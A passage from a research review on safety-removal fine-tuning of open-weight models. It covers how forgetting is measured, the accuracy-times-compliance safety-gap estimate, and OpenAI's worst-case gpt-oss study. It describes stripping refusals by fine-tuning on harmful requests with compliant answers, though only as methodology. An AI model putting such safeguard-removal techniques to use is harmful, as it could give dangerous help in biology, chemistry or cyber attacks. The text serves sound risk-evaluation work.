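| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU | 4.3 | 24.0 | 6.2 | 2.7 | 8.7 | 0.1 |
| | IFEval | 26.3 | 20.8 | 24.6 | 3.9 | 21.6 | 0.3 |

In the larger model, nearly all of the forgetting disappeared even though the answers still came from an outside source. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that outside answers are the main cause of forgetting. Chen and colleagues had also tried smaller steps when training on saved answers, but their model didn't learn enough. Joshi and colleagues probably did better because they took more steps per pass.

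Fresh answers still had some advantage in the smaller model, which lost 2.7 to 3.9 points with small steps and at most 0.3 with GRPO. Joshi and colleagues also found an advantage for fresh answers when they compared supervised training with self-distillation on Qwen2.5-7B. In self-distillation, the model writes an answer, and training moves its predictions at each point in that answer closer to those of a copy that can see the correct solution. For each method, they chose the settings with the highest sum of gain and retention.

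Supervised training and self-distillation did about equally well on chemistry and tool use. On US bar exam questions, supervised training gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. The model's MATH score fell from 72.3 to 52.9 after supervised training but only to 70.0 after self-distillation. Learning from its own text did not protect the model's instruction-following score, which fell by about 23 points with both methods.

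Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of step sizes before the damage became severe. Fresh answers therefore help less when the training is carefully tuned, unless the new task requires large steps. Safety removal may sometimes require them. In the TokenBuncher experiments, small steps on the dataset's answers preserved Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning but left most of its refusals in place.

### Changing the topic instead of the author

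Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) concluded in *CapTrack* that changing the training data does not reliably reduce forgetting. They trained models with 8 to 14 billion parameters either on a mixture of legal and general data or on an equally large sample of Tulu 3, a general instruction collection. Neither dataset was consistently better across tests of knowledge, behaviour and instruction following. Removing the general data from the legal mixture helped some abilities and harmed others.

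These comparisons vary the topic of the data. Neither dataset came from the target models, so the results don't show whether training on the models' own answers would have caused less forgetting.

In a small set of GRPO runs on legal questions, models learned from their own text and their scores fell by roughly 4% on average. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) did about as well using fixed pairs of better and worse answers, with every change measured against the starting model. When Thede and colleagues matched the amount of data, the mix of topics and the step size, DPO lowered scores by 2.7% and supervised fine-tuning by 12.7%. A training objective that keeps a model close to its starting point may therefore limit forgetting even when the text is fixed.

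Large training runs by AI companies point the same way. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 released models with the versions they started from. The models included several that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. They reported supervised and reinforcement-learning training on reasoning together because the patterns of forgetting were so similar. Reasoning training that started from a base model generally caused little forgetting, though losses were moderate on general knowledge and large on questions about culture. Unlike the targets of safety removal, however, base models have no assistant training to lose. In models that were already instruction-tuned, Harmon and colleagues found little forgetting after training on small reasoning datasets and no consistent pattern after training on large ones.

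## How the loss is measured, and what it does to estimates of risk

Fine-tuning can greatly lower a model's score on one test and barely change its score on another, because different tests require different abilities. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals may therefore miss the damage, which complicates risk assessment.

### What each kind of test detects

The tests in these studies fall into four broad kinds:

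| Kind of test | Examples | What it mainly measures | Other possible causes of a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | MMLU, MMLU-Pro | Stored knowledge | The model doesn't name an option |
| Worked problems | GSM8K, MATH | Reasoning over several steps | The model skips its working or runs out of tokens |
| Checkable instructions | IFEval | Control over the form of an answer | The model has learned one fixed format |
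| Judged text | MT-Bench, AlpacaEval | Fluency, relevance and usefulness | The judge prefers another length or style |

Multiple-choice tests demand the least of a model, especially if the evaluator only checks which option has the highest probability, as Yang and colleagues did. Suppose the probability that a model's first token is "I", the start of a refusal, is 0.90, and the probabilities for the letters A to D are 0.02, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. The model would nearly always refuse, but the evaluator would record B. This method measures a model's knowledge separately from its tendency to refuse, but it can't detect a loss of fluency.

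In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the non-profit FAR.AI scored models this way. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested them on WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Accuracy hardly changed. But when another language model rated the quality of their replies to 100 harmless trivia questions, the fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 points lower than the originals, with smaller losses in larger models. Fine-tuning on safe answers also lowered quality, so harmful content can't be the only cause. A weight edit like Halloran's left quality almost unchanged. The paper describes the 51 answers as high-quality but doesn't name their source, so we can't tell from this result whether the source mattered.

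Conversely, a model can know an answer but lose the mark because of its format. Hossain and colleagues tested a Llama 3 8B model that had gone through TAR, a defence against tampering. It scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. In 22% of its replies it gave no letter, often writing out the text of an option instead. When a language model graded the replies by their meaning, the score rose to 24%. Format therefore accounted for about 6 of the 27 missing points, and wrong answers for the rest.

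For the other regraded models, the two methods agreed 98.4% of the time, so this kind of format failure was rare. But if a model has learned to skip its working and gets the sum wrong, more generous grading can't show whether it could still have solved the problem.

Hossain and colleagues also checked whether different scores fall together, using 48 combinations of model and attack. In 28 of them, MMLU-Pro fell by at least a tenth. In 79% to 89% of those cases, so did the score on each of four other tests, which covered instruction following, conversation, mathematics and programming. The researchers take this as support for using MMLU-Pro alone. But because these percentages cover only the cases in which MMLU-Pro fell, they don't show how often the other scores fell while MMLU-Pro held steady, which is what matters when a study reports no loss. In one of Halloran's models, for example, instruction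 following fell far more than MMLU.

WMDP scores usually moved in the same direction as MMLU-Pro scores, but by less. Scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, did not correlate with MMLU-Pro scores. Some of the tests closest to the risks that evaluators care about may therefore be poor at detecting damage from fine-tuning.

### Why the refusal rate misleads

Even after someone removes a model's safeguards, its refusal rate is a poor measure of what it can do, because a model that answers every request with nonsense never refuses.

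StrongREJECT, the scoring method Hossain and colleagues used, partly addresses this problem by also rating how specific and convincing each answer is. After malicious fine-tuning, the smallest Qwen3 base model refused 12% of harmful requests and the 8-billion-parameter model refused 10%. Their harmfulness scores differed more, at 0.76 and 0.84, because the smaller model was less capable and gave vaguer, less convincing answers, not because its safeguards were stronger.

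Hossain and colleagues also limited how much a model's MMLU-Pro score could drop, partly because a convincing answer can still be wrong.

Automatic judges can also rate a model as dangerous when it is actually broken. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions whose answers were single letters. The model then began answering safety questions with single characters too. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, rated many of these replies unsafe. For the version with the best science score, it rated 48.7% of replies harmful, up from 27.0% before training. The researchers conclude that these ratings reflected a lack of capability rather than a lack of safety. An evaluator who relied on the classifier might think that training had removed a model's safeguards when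 it had mostly removed its ability to reply.

### Accuracy multiplied by compliance

Dombrowski and colleagues combine knowledge and willingness in one number. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as its ability to give accurate, usable help with harmful requests, and estimate it as

E = a × c

Here a is the model's accuracy on WMDP and c is the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is the difference in E between a model without safeguards and the released version. A direct test would need realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, but the researchers knew of no such test, and publishing one could be a security risk. They measured compliance on 1,111 open-ended questions that a language model generated about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks.

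They applied the measure to Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size, from about 55% to about 85%. Most of the released models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, so their E stayed below 0.05 whatever their size. The 70-billion-parameter model complied more often, even as released. Without safeguards, models complied with up to 95% of requests. At that rate, E would be about 0.52 for the smallest model and about 0.81 for the largest.

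The safety gap therefore widened with model size, mainly because larger models contain more knowledge. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Dombrowski and colleagues caution that two model families are too few to establish a general rule.

Poor training answers could distort this estimate. Suppose a model would have an accuracy of 0.55 after a clean removal of its refusals, but an evaluator trains it on answers that fit it badly and its accuracy drops to 0.40. If it complies with 95% of requests either way, E is 0.38 instead of 0.52, which makes the model look safer than it is.

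The drop in E understates the damage because E also counts lucky guesses. With four options, random guessing gets about a quarter of the questions right, which gives an E of 0.24 at 95% compliance. The model's accuracy above chance has halved, from 0.30 to 0.15, while E has fallen by only 27%.

In the Llama 3 experiments, however, fine-tuning hardly changed accuracy on WMDP, so poor training answers may seldom lower E as much as in this example. The loss showed up in the quality of written replies. E doesn't account for that quality, so it may even be too high for the particular model under test. Tests that require long answers or many steps are more likely to underestimate risk, because damage from poor training data is more likely to lower their scores.

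According to FAR.AI's summary of the work, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, the toolkit's training sets are deliberately small and may not bring out everything a model can do, and broader data could give different results.

Multiplying the two rates also assumes that they are independent, meaning that the model is equally likely to know the answer whether or not it complies. If both rates applied to the same questions, the share that the model answered correctly would lie somewhere between

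max(0, a + c − 1) and min(a, c)

With an accuracy of 0.55 and compliance of 0.95, the range is 0.50 to 0.55, so the assumption hardly matters. With compliance of only 0.50, the range is 0.05 to 0.50, and the product, about 0.28, could be far off. The true figure would be near the bottom of the range if the model still refused mainly questions on the subjects it knew best. The measure is least reliable when fine-tuning has removed only some of the refusals.

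In the toolkit, the two rates come from different sets of questions. The WMDP questions are mostly harmless in themselves, and the model only has to pick an option. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that E will be too high if models are worse at answering openly dangerous questions.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published an attempt to measure the most harm someone could do with gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

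Wallace and colleagues report that they could bring gpt-oss's refusal rate close to zero while keeping its scores on tests such as GPQA. Removing refusals shows only what a model can already do, so they also trained gpt-oss to become more capable in the two fields. A determined attacker could do the same, and a model could also gain dangerous skills from harmless training in science or computer security.

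The researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was weaker than o3 overall on OpenAI's own tests and about level with it on tests by the non-profit SecureBio. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but wouldn't advance them substantially. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

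A refusal rate can be a poor measure of what a model can do. The released gpt-oss never refused on the cybersecurity tests, so training it to comply more readily could not raise its scores. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too early on promising approaches. In biology, by contrast, scores rose partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable.

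In a small test, Wallace and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train gpt-oss on another OpenAI model's successful solutions to cybersecurity tasks, both in the original wording and as reworded by gpt-oss. Neither version improved gpt-oss's scores, so making outside answers more familiar was evidently not enough to teach it new skills. But the experiment concerned skills and not refusals, so it doesn't show which answers would do more damage in safety removal.

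The comparison with other models is uneven because the researchers fine-tuned only gpt-oss. The other models could pose more risk after fine-tuning than their scores indicate. The researchers also say they may not have reached gpt-oss's full capability, since their training data was limited and they gave the model only simple tools.

Any such study shows that a model can do at least as much harm as the study measured. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) presents simulated attacks as a way to get tighter upper limits on what someone could extract from a model. The results are upper limits only if no real attacker can train the model better than the evaluator did. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it remains unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering.

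### Comparing models at the same level of capability

Researchers who study fine-tuning and safety often choose their training settings with little explanation, even though those settings can decide the result. Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose that researchers first set a capability goal, such as high accuracy on a particular task, then choose the settings that best reach it, and only then measure safety.

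Four Llama and Qwen3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on harmless tasks with checkable answers, generally became more harmful over the first two passes through the data. In later passes they became safer again, while their accuracy on the task mostly kept rising. A researcher who stopped training early would therefore report a greater loss of safety than one who continued until the model was good at the task.

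The same problem affects tests of defences. SafeLoRA is a method meant to preserve refusals by adjusting the weight changes that fine-tuning produces. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model after training on GSM8K:

| Version | Accuracy on GSM8K | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary LoRA, most accurate | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, safest | 49.7% | 2.5% |
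| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.8% | 3.2% |

The safest version had learned very little, so its low rate of harmful replies is weak evidence that the defence works. The two most accurate versions make a fairer comparison. At almost the same accuracy, SafeLoRA roughly halved the rate of harmful replies.

Safety removal isn't meant to teach the model a task, as harmless fine-tuning is, but the principle still applies. An evaluator can train a separate copy of the model on each set of answers until the copies comply equally often, then compare how much ability each has left. Alternatively, the evaluator can allow a fixed loss of ability, as Hossain and colleagues did, and compare compliance. The measure of ability should include written tasks that take several steps.

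### What an evaluator should disclose

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine its methods. One of them, the evaluation organisation METR (2025), asked for refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, with failures due to refusal separated from failures due to lack of ability. In response, OpenAI published results for a version trained only to stop refusing, and METR counted the request as met.

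Such a version is useful, but testing it on dangerous questions alone can't show all the damage. Its score rises over the released model's because it now answers, but the training may also have weakened it, which would lower the score. To measure that weakening, an evaluator also needs scores from before and after the training on harmless tests that the released model doesn't refuse. These should cover all four kinds of test, and the evaluator should report how many failures were refusals, unusable formats or wrong answers.

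A report should also state where the training answers came from and whether they were filtered or reworded. Readers need this information to judge whether a low score reflects the model or the data, though it wasn't among the six high-urgency requests that METR published.

The evaluator should give the average perplexity of the training answers under the target model before training, preferably beside the figure for the target's own answers to similar requests. A perplexity of 4 means little alone, because the normal value depends on the model and the kind of text. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend separately measuring the perplexity of the trained model's replies, which they did with GPT-2, an older language model. High values can reveal incoherent replies that a safety classifier might misjudge.

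None of this requires the evaluator to publish harmful text. Lermen and colleagues, for example, could have named the source of their answers and still withheld the dataset. If even a description of the data seems too risky to publish, outside reviewers can see the description in confidence, as METR did when OpenAI gave it a detailed account of its training data under a non-disclosure agreement.

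Tse and colleagues, who work at Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, say that worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning is necessary before releasing open weights. They also say that estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain for open-weight models than for models that stay behind a company's interface, and that reports should reflect this. Evaluators can show some of this uncertainty by removing the refusals with answers from more than one source and publishing every result. In the hypothetical example, an evaluator who tried both sets of answers would find values of 0.38 and 0.52. The higher value should guide the decision about release, since an attacker could reach it too.
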